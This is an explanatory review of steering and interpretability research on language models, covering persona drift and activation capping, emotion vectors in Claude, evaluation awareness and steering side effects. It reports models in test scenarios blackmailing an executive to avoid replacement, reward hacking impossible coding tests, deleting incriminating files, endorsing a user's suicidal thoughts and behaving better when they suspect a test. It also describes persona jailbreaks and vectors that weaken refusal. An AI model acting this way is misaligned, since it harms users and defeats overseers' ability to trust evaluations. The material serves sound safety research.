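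The movement is also reversible. In one conversation Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it consistently answered unethical questions. Several requests for ordinary explanations then brought it back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

Smaller models seem to differ in how fast they leave the Assistant role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the detached Assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling. When users expressed strong emotions, these features sometimes became active even though nobody had asked the model to play a role, and the model turned theatrical. Gemma 3 4B did this immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

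Some of the resulting behaviour was dangerous. In simulated conversations, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user said that relatives were worried. Llama was talking to a distressed user who had become attached to it, and it failed to recognise the user's suicidal thoughts and endorsed them. These are selected cases with artificial users, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

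### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant shifts every activation, including those that were already normal, and may make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its component along the axis falls below a limit:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h,v⟩ is its dot product with the activation h, and τ is the lower limit that the "cap" enforces. If the dot product is at least τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the dot product to τ.

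With v = (1,0) and τ = 1, the activation (0,4) has a dot product of 0 with v. The minimum is 0 − 1 = −1, and subtracting −1 times v gives (1,4). The activation (3,4) has a dot product of 3, which is above τ, so it stays the same.

To choose τ, the researchers measured where 912,000 responses fell along the axis, some from the default Assistant and others from models playing roles. They tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They appear to count percentiles down from the Assistant end, since they describe the 1st as stricter than the 25th.

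The chosen limit is close to the average for default Assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the limit, and capping slightly alters those too. Anthropic nevertheless calls capping a "light-touch intervention" that leaves most behaviour untouched.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues compared blocks of adjacent layers at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers reported no capping results for Gemma.

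With these settings, harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. (Anthropic's summary of the study says "roughly 50%".) The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would leave 26 to 35% of them working. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence were essentially unchanged, and some settings improved them slightly.

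These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing many settings on the same jailbreaks and ability tests, and the best score in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. The chosen setting then worked well on the simulated conversations, where the capped Qwen hedged about AI consciousness and both models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people. This is a useful check, but it involves only a handful of conversations, and a fresh set of jailbreaks would have tested the 60% figure better.

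The results depend on the direction as well as the method. Capping along the first principal component, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful responses less than capping along the axis itself in both models.

Other researchers have since adapted capping for a different purpose. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a cap to keep a steered model describing a concept in coherent English instead of acting it out. The cap is halfway between the tails of two ranges of activations, one recorded while the model describes concepts and the other while it acts them out.

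### The Assistant in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports a replication that supports the original result in English. Using only 30 roles and 50 questions, the researchers computed an axis for Qwen 3 32B that had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The axis therefore doesn't depend much on which roles are chosen.

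The axis depends much more on the language. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 other languages and computed a separate axis for each. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so random error explains only a little of the gap. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the less its axis resembles the English one. Chinese is an exception, with plenty of text but a similarity of only 0.62. The translations came from a language model and nobody checked them by hand, which could account for part of the differences.

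In all 30 languages other than English, the model's default activations fall below the limit calibrated in English. Capping with that limit would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, and the change would be greatest in those with the least text. Yoo and colleagues measured only the activations and did not test whether capping makes these replies worse.

The steering tests were more encouraging. Across nine languages, a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character got clear help with harmful requests 51% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 23%, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate slightly more with the language's own axis than with the English one, by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

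### A character, a trait or a manner of speaking

An edit along the Assistant Axis might select a whole character, a single trait such as harmlessness, or only a manner of speaking.

Some evidence suggests that the axis reflects the model's manner. The traits furthest from the Assistant end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic", and extreme steering produces poetry whatever the prompt. The axis also comes from activations averaged over the response text, which carries tone as well as decisions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) shows the risk of capturing tone instead of decisions by comparing axes read from a model's reasoning with axes read from its responses to the same scenarios. In one example about risk-taking, steering with the reasoning axis made the model explain why a bigger swing from a high platform was worth the danger. With the response axis, it described the jump vividly but gave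 no reason for choosing it.

A model can also adopt a persona without changing its decisions. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), characters could describe their personas accurately in interviews and still choose what the model would have chosen without a persona. At about three quarters of the decision points, the model's default action already suited the character, so playing the character often required no change.

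However, the axis must control more than manner, because the model recommended a boycott instead of a cyberattack. If it had only adopted a consultant's tone, it would still have recommended the cyberattack.

The case for a single trait is weak too. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play one of the 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, recorded its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The further the model was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these figures mean that position accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful responses. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

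The angel and the demon are both far from the Assistant, so the axis does not measure harmfulness. In the two-dimensional example, we could place the angel at (0,4) and the demon at (0,−4), with the second coordinate standing for good or bad intentions. Capping at τ = 1 moves them to (1,4) and (1,−4), which brings both closer to the Assistant but leaves the difference in their intentions unchanged. Capping can still reduce harm in practice, because responses near the Assistant end were rarely harmful.

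The idea that a model has a whole character fits a wider theory of how chat models work. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A model that learns to give a certain answer becomes more like a character who would give that answer, and takes on that character's other traits.

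Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also leads it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Nothing in the code mentions either, but someone who secretly sabotages a program is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same, but writing it is now a sign of obedience. This difference is hard to explain if training only strengthens separate habits, one for each kind of output.

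*The Assistant Axis* adds some evidence that traits with little logical connection vary together inside the model. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, the main component had "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. But one component isn't enough to describe every character, so the traits don't all vary together.

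The features that Danilov and colleagues found suggest that a persona's traits are only loosely bundled. A model playing a dog or an English teacher kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others for tone and subject matter. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked this core. Strengthening certain features made a persona behave like the Assistant, for instance by repeatedly offering help, though it still claimed to be the same character. A role may therefore be something the Assistant puts on, and some of the role's traits may be separately adjustable. The main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and found only 15 features that bring out the Assistant, so larger models may be organised differently.

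Even if capping keeps a whole character in place, it does not improve that character. Anthropic therefore distinguishes constructing a persona from stabilising it. In the restaurant example, capping ensures that the usual waiter comes to the table, but he will still recommend the lobster if he has always wanted large bills.

The Assistant's motives may also not be the only ones that matter. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. On one view, the network is like a simulator with no aims of its own, so the only goals are the Assistant's. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. If so, capping would make the network play the Assistant more consistently without changing the network's own goals.

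## Emotion concepts and the belief of being tested in Claude

A model that stays in its usual character can still behave worse under pressure, or when it detects no sign of a test. In one set of experiments on Claude, Anthropic researchers added and subtracted vectors for emotions such as desperation. In another, they used vectors to weaken the model's recognition that it was being tested. Although neither kind of vector represents a goal, both changed how often Claude did things its developers had trained it not to do, such as blackmailing someone or deleting evidence.

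### Vectors for 171 emotion words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and made a vector for each:

1. Have the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels the emotion, 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
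2. Record the residual stream on each story and average it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. Average over the emotion's 1,200 stories, and subtract the average over all the emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most, so that the vector picks up fewer unrelated features of the writing.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user sounded equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger and not the user's mood.

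Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion representations mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, and do not by themselves persistently track the emotional state of any character, including the Assistant. Readings taken just before a reply predicted its emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings from the end of the user's message (0.59). When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The model can still keep track of someone's emotions over a long conversation, because attention gives it access to what it represented at earlier tokens.

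### Steering a choice between two activities

To test whether the vectors affect what Claude chooses, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, some appealing, some dull and some harmful. They asked the model which of two activities, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and took the letter with the higher logit as its choice. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs (64 × 63), so every activity appeared under both letters. This guards against the bias towards one letter that Tan and colleagues found in other models.

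The researchers summarised the choices as Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players by their results against one another. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing the activity. An activity's Elo score tended to be higher the more strongly it activated "blissful" (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more strongly it activated "hostile" (−0.74).

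For the steering experiment, they split the activities into two groups of 32. Whenever an activity from the first group appeared in a question, they added an emotion vector to the tokens that described it, at half the average length of the residual stream. They left the other group unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

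expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two activities start with equal scores and steering raises one by 212 points, the model picks that one in about 77% of comparisons. If steering instead lowers it by 303 points, the model picks it in about 15%.

The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. How strongly a vector's activity had correlated with the original Elo scores largely predicted how far steering with it changed the scores, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors. Some vectors raised the scores and others lowered them, in line with these predictions, so steering was not just disrupting the model.

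### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The emails it reads show that the company will soon replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Anthropic reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised the snapshot's rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

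Other emotions had less predictable effects. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, perhaps because the model hesitated less. Moderate anger also made blackmail more common, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over the executive.

The second test used programming tasks whose requirements nobody could meet honestly. In one, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the program earns the reward without doing the task. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating,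 and subsided once the shortcut passed.

Steering confirmed that the vector had some influence. Reward hacking became more common when the researchers added "desperate" and less common when they added "calm". When they subtracted "calm", the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text would have had no warning. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence sycophancy.

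An informal replication, *Gemotions*, used the open model Gemma 4 31B and stories written by a different model. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. These differences are in the same direction as Anthropic's but small. With 100 runs per condition, chance could easily produce a gap of three points. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

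Anthropic has since found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, where representations of desperation grew stronger as the model kept failing a task and dropped when it cheated. Activity alone is weaker evidence of a cause than steering, as a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 shows. During training, which mistakenly rewarded the answer 48, the model sometimes calculated that an answer was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48, with complaints such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". Anthropic found a feature for panic active in these episodes. But the same feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning without any sign of distress, and the researchers traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active when the model read the problem, so the panic may have accompanied the error without causing it.

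The names of these vectors can also suggest too much. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, argues that an emotion in a person or animal reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's emotion representations alter its output without this wider change. If that is right, "desperation" here names a pattern that makes certain behaviour more likely, and comparing the model to a desperate person could mislead anyone trying to predict its other behaviour.

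### Weakening the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes good test results harder to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and hardly ever misbehaved when it did. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes how researchers used steering to check whether this awareness was causing the good behaviour.

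The researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each vector at every token, tuning the strength by hand to get the largest effect that didn't badly garble the text, and excluded any responses that were still garbled.

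The main test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which offer the model a chance to benefit from misconduct. The other two tests covered research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
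| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention a test less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. The researchers also steered with ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions, so steering strongly in an arbitrary direction is not enough to make the model misbehave. The control is less exact for the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The 8–9% rate of misaligned actions is also the highest of 14 results, and amounts to only eight or nine responses to 100 prompts.

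In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students, and it has a chance to delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user", it did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every obvious action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

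The researchers also ran 50 longer conversations in which another model played an auditor and tried to provoke misconduct. Steering against several of the vectors increased misaligned behaviour, and the largest increases were much larger than those from random features. In one conversation, the model decided to train a program on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while acknowledging that this broke the company's policy. In general, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios but did not pursue misaligned goals unprompted. One would expect more initiative if weakening evaluation awareness had uncovered a hidden plan.

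Even when steering weakened its awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions about 11% of the time. Sonnet 4's rate on research sabotage was over 40%. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that some but not all of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness.

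Results for later models have been similar. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting these representations in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

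### Reading unspoken awareness

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses the cases in which it recognises one and doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that translates activations into text. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

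loss = |h − reconstruction|²

The researchers measure quality by comparing this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0 and the pair achieves 0.3, the pair explains 70% of the variance. Their finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80%.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also make them sound more like thoughts than the activations warrant. Descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims about general themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable.

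To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each response into descriptions. They counted a response as aware if even one description mentioned a test. This rule is lenient enough that if each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware by accident. The researchers therefore applied the same rule to 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

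Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which it mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses. In one blackmail run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion. A description of its activations in that run read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

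Two further checks support the measure. In the first, steering towards evaluation awareness increased measured awareness on six evaluations, and steering against it reduced it. This is the weaker evidence because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the descriptions may partly reflect the vector itself, whether or not it changed the model's later computation. The second check avoids this problem by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

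Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that a reading of 20% means the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The method also underestimated awareness on the blackmail evaluation, where more responses mentioned a test than the autoencoder flagged. The method is useful mainly for comparing evaluations. Even so, a developer who relied on the model's own remarks would have missed most of the evaluations on which Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness.

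### Telling an aim, a belief and a state apart

Suppose a steered model deletes the incriminating files that the unsteered model left alone. It may have acquired a new aim, such as keeping its position at the company. It may have the same aims but no longer believe it is being tested. Or its aims and beliefs may be unchanged, but it may be in a different state, a temporary condition that alters how it acts on them. A rushed waiter, for example, may add up a bill carelessly even though he is as honest as ever and knows the prices.

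The deleted files look the same in all three cases. This ambiguity also arose when the maze agent ignored its cheese. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to keep the vector in place and change the situation. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the situation | New aim: keep its position | Changed belief: this is no test | Changed state: desperation |
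|---|---|---|---|
| Give it convincing evidence of a test | Still tries to keep its position, perhaps less openly | Leaves the files alone again | Little change |
| Lock the files, but leave another dishonest way to keep its position | Takes the other way | Acts as the unsteered model does when it takes a scenario to be real | Takes the nearest shortcut, even a useless one |
| Give it a difficult task that has no bearing on its position | No change | Changes only if it would have suspected a test | Cuts corners |

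The results for desperation fit the last column best. The same vector increased blackmail, where the model's position was at stake, and cheating on programming tasks, where it was not. A new desire to stay in service would explain only the blackmail. The results for strong anger fit too, since exposing the affair was drastic but did nothing to keep the model in service.

However, the "desperate" vector may also encode a belief. It came from stories about characters in desperate situations, and it makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, which describe circumstances as much as feelings. The "terrified" vector's activation likewise changed with the size of a dose. Adding "desperate" could therefore make the model represent its situation as worse than it is, with less time and fewer options. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model factual questions about the scenario,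 as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked whether a request could cause harm. They could also check whether an emotion vector changes the model's suspicion that the blackmail scenario is a test, which would be another way for the vector to affect behaviour.

Steering against evaluation awareness is meant to change a belief, and the evidence partly supports the view that it does. The pairs of prompts contrast tests with real situations without mentioning good or bad conduct. Still, Anthropic can't rule out that some vectors mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would weaken both. Awareness might also affect behaviour by bringing the model's principles to mind, without any calculation about who is watching. It would be useful to compare the steered model with an unsteered one given prompts realistic enough that it doesn't suspect a test. If the two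 misbehave equally often and in the same ways, the vector probably changed the belief and little else.

Changing a model's belief can also show what its motives already were. If a model started lying and sabotaging once it stopped suspecting a test, its earlier good behaviour would have come from a motive to pass tests. Sonnet 4.5 mostly continued to behave well, which is mild evidence that its good behaviour does not depend on believing it is being tested. The evidence is only mild because the steering may not have removed that belief completely.

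Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a cleaner example of an edited belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers. With the formula present, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description of one token at the end of the formula. They turned both versions back into activations and added a multiple of the difference at that token alone. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect.

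This looks like a change in the model's beliefs about the reward, but a loss of interest in the reward would also produce odd numbers, because the user had asked for one. Asking for an even number would distinguish the two explanations. A model that still seeks reward but now represents even numbers as penalised should give an odd number despite the request, while a model that no longer seeks reward should give an even one. The researchers warn that the original behaviour is fragile, since it depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when they used the public version of the model. It is therefore a good illustration of a test but provides little evidence about Claude in general use.

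### Whether a steered preference is a changed motive

Of these experiments, the one on preferences seems to come closest to changing a motive. A preference is at least about what the model favours, whereas the evaluation-awareness vectors concern what situation the model thinks it is in. The effect on preferences also appeared across many pairs of activities, in both orders, and its size was largely predictable. It was much more consistent than the effect of the power-seeking vectors, which reversed when the answer changed letters.

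The main objection is that the researchers added the vector only to the words describing an activity. A diner who always orders the most delicious dish will order the soup if somebody writes "delicious" next to it on the menu. The word changes his opinion of the soup but not his taste in food. Similarly, Claude may always have tended to choose whatever it represents as pleasant, and the vector may have changed only which activities it represented that way. The original correlations support this reading, because the unsteered model already preferred the activities that activated "blissful".

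One could reply that opinions of this kind are part of what we mean by wanting something. If a person comes to find gardening blissful and chooses it over everything else, most of us would say that they now want to garden, not just that they want bliss. But we would also expect them to buy seeds, ask about the weather and give something up for a free afternoon. Claude only chose a letter, and did not have to carry out the activity or find another way to it when the direct route was closed. Anthropic also cautions in the system card for Mythos Preview that a model's reports about itself may follow the wording of the prompt or repeat phrases from training without reflecting any stable preference.

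A stronger experiment would steer the model's response to "format data into tables", then remove the vector from that phrase and offer choices that lead to the activity without naming it, such as volunteering for a job with a lot of spreadsheets. It would also let the model act on its choice and put obstacles in the way. If Claude kept finding ways to work on tables, the edit would have produced a motive in the thin sense. Sofroniew and colleagues found a change in how the model evaluates an option while the vector is applied to it. That is closer to a motive than a false belief about where the cheese is, but it falls short of a disposition to bring something about.

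## What else changes when one disposition is steered

Adding a vector for desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive and to cheat on programming tasks. Researchers call it entanglement when steering one behaviour changes others that nobody targeted. If every edit to one disposition changes several others, either the dispositions aren't separate or the edits are too imprecise to show that they are.

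### Measuring entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured entanglement across 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety*, called *SteeringControl* in a 2025 version. They steered three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, towards five targets: less refusal of harmful requests, fewer answers that contradict a supplied text, fewer invented facts, less open prejudice and less stereotyping. After each edit, they also tested untargeted behaviours, such as sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

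They compared five methods:

- DIM removes a difference-of-means direction at every layer.
- ACE removes the same kind of direction at one layer, then restores the amount that is normal for the contrasting prompts.
- CAA is contrastive activation addition, applied only to the tokens after the user's instruction.
- PCA adds the main axis of variation among the activations.
- LAT adds the main axis of variation among differences between random pairs of activations, at several layers.

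The researchers searched for the best layer and strength for each method. They discarded any edit that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If steering raises a score from 60% to 80%, effectiveness is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on untargeted datasets:

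entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If four untargeted scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the squared changes average 25/4, and entanglement is the square root of that, 2.5 points. This formula counts an improvement the same as a harm, so Siu and colleagues also separated the two. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger on the whole and accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

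### The worst combinations

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, pooled over methods and models and leaving out political views.

| Untargeted behaviour | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
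| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Removing refusal had the largest side effects. Social behaviours got worse by up to 76% in individual tests, and moral judgement by up to 26% when refusal was the target. No developer would remove refusal to make a model safer, so these figures are more relevant to jailbroken models than to well-meant steering. Siu and colleagues left out the opposite edit, adding a refusal direction, because it is known to make models refuse everything.

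Steering the same behavior could also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%.

No method was best throughout. In the main comparison, ACE had both the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement (9.68, for removing refusal from Qwen) and the worst (−0.96, for reducing hallucination in Gemma). A negative ratio means that the targeted behaviour got worse. LAT scored 8.37 for reducing bias in Qwen, but mainly because it changed little else, since no bias edit achieved even 20% of the possible improvement.

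The results for social behaviours are the least certain. They come from about 110 prompts per behaviour, and the grades, which a language model assigned, match human judgements less often than the grades for refusal and invented facts do.

### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Developers are more likely to steer a trait such as power-seeking, and doing so can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors made by contrastive activation addition. Depending on the behaviour steered, jailbreak success rates rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions for refusal, similar to how the cheerfulness vector in the two-dimensional example also increased formality.

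Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness can also weaken a model's safeguards. Adding these vectors to Llama 3.1 8B raised the average success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 12.5%. If overlap with refusal were the whole explanation, subtracting the vectors should have made the models safer. It mostly did in two Qwen models, but in Llama both adding and subtracting tended to weaken the safeguards.

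### A vector from insecure code

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the finetuned and original models on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added this average to the original model's activations and gave the model 613 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI benchmarks. They counted an answer as misaligned if a language model judged it harmful and coherent.

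| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Misaligned, StrongREJECT (%) | Misaligned, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Finetuned on insecure code | 19.8 | 28.7 |
| Original plus insecure-code vector | 23.3 | 35.3 |
| Finetuned on secure code | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| Original plus secure-code vector | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Misaligned answers became more common in all 16 categories of request. In five other models, the vector produced misaligned answers 11 to 62% of the time, always more often than finetuning did. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5-27B.

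The rates depended heavily on steering strength. In a separate test on StrongREJECT that edited different layers, 0.3% of answers were misaligned at the lowest strength, 37.4% at a middle one and none at the highest. Only 4 of the 313 answers at the highest strength were still coherent, so the zero does not mean the model had become safe again. The rates also varied between tests that used the same layers and strength. On StrongREJECT, the main test gave 23.3% and another gave 33.6%.

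Finetuning on secure code produced about half as many misaligned answers as finetuning on insecure code, so some of the damage seems to come from finetuning itself. Yet the vector from the secure-code model had no such effect. That vector is an average difference in activations, which evidently leaves out some of what finetuning changes.

"Misaligned" also has a narrower meaning here than in the original work on emergent misalignment, where models volunteered a wish to harm people. Cao and colleagues note that such models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, according to a follow-up by the researchers who discovered the effect. The two benchmarks contain only direct requests, so the vector may have weakened refusal without giving the model worse aims.

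### Earlier findings on how far the effect spreads

Cao and colleagues summarise three studies from 2025 with differing results. Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors spread only a little from one domain to another. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors optimised to make a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, which are closer to the original tests of emergent misalignment than requests for harmful help are. Soligo and colleagues showed that finetuning can cause emergent misalignment even with a rank-one adapter, which restricts the change to a single dimension.

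Cao and colleagues think the disagreement comes from how each team made its vectors, and the contrast between secure and insecure code partly supports this. A vector taken from a finetuned model contains the average of everything training changed on those prompts, so it should have broader effects than a vector built from a few contrasting answers. But Dunefsky and Cohan's vectors did not come from a finetuned model and still had broad effects, so this can't be the full explanation.

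### Three explanations for side effects

Steering one disposition may change another because the two share a cause, such as the character the model is playing. The vector may represent several things at once, as when a vector for self-awareness also weakens refusal. Or the edit may damage the model in general, with refusal among the first behaviors to fail. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results in control experiments.

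| Control | Shared cause | Several things in one vector | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Little effect | Little effect, unless it happens to overlap with refusal | Similar side effects |
| Capability tests | Scores hold | Scores hold | Scores fall |
| Vector cleaned of the part behind the side effect | Intended effect goes too | Intended effect stays | Side effects stay |

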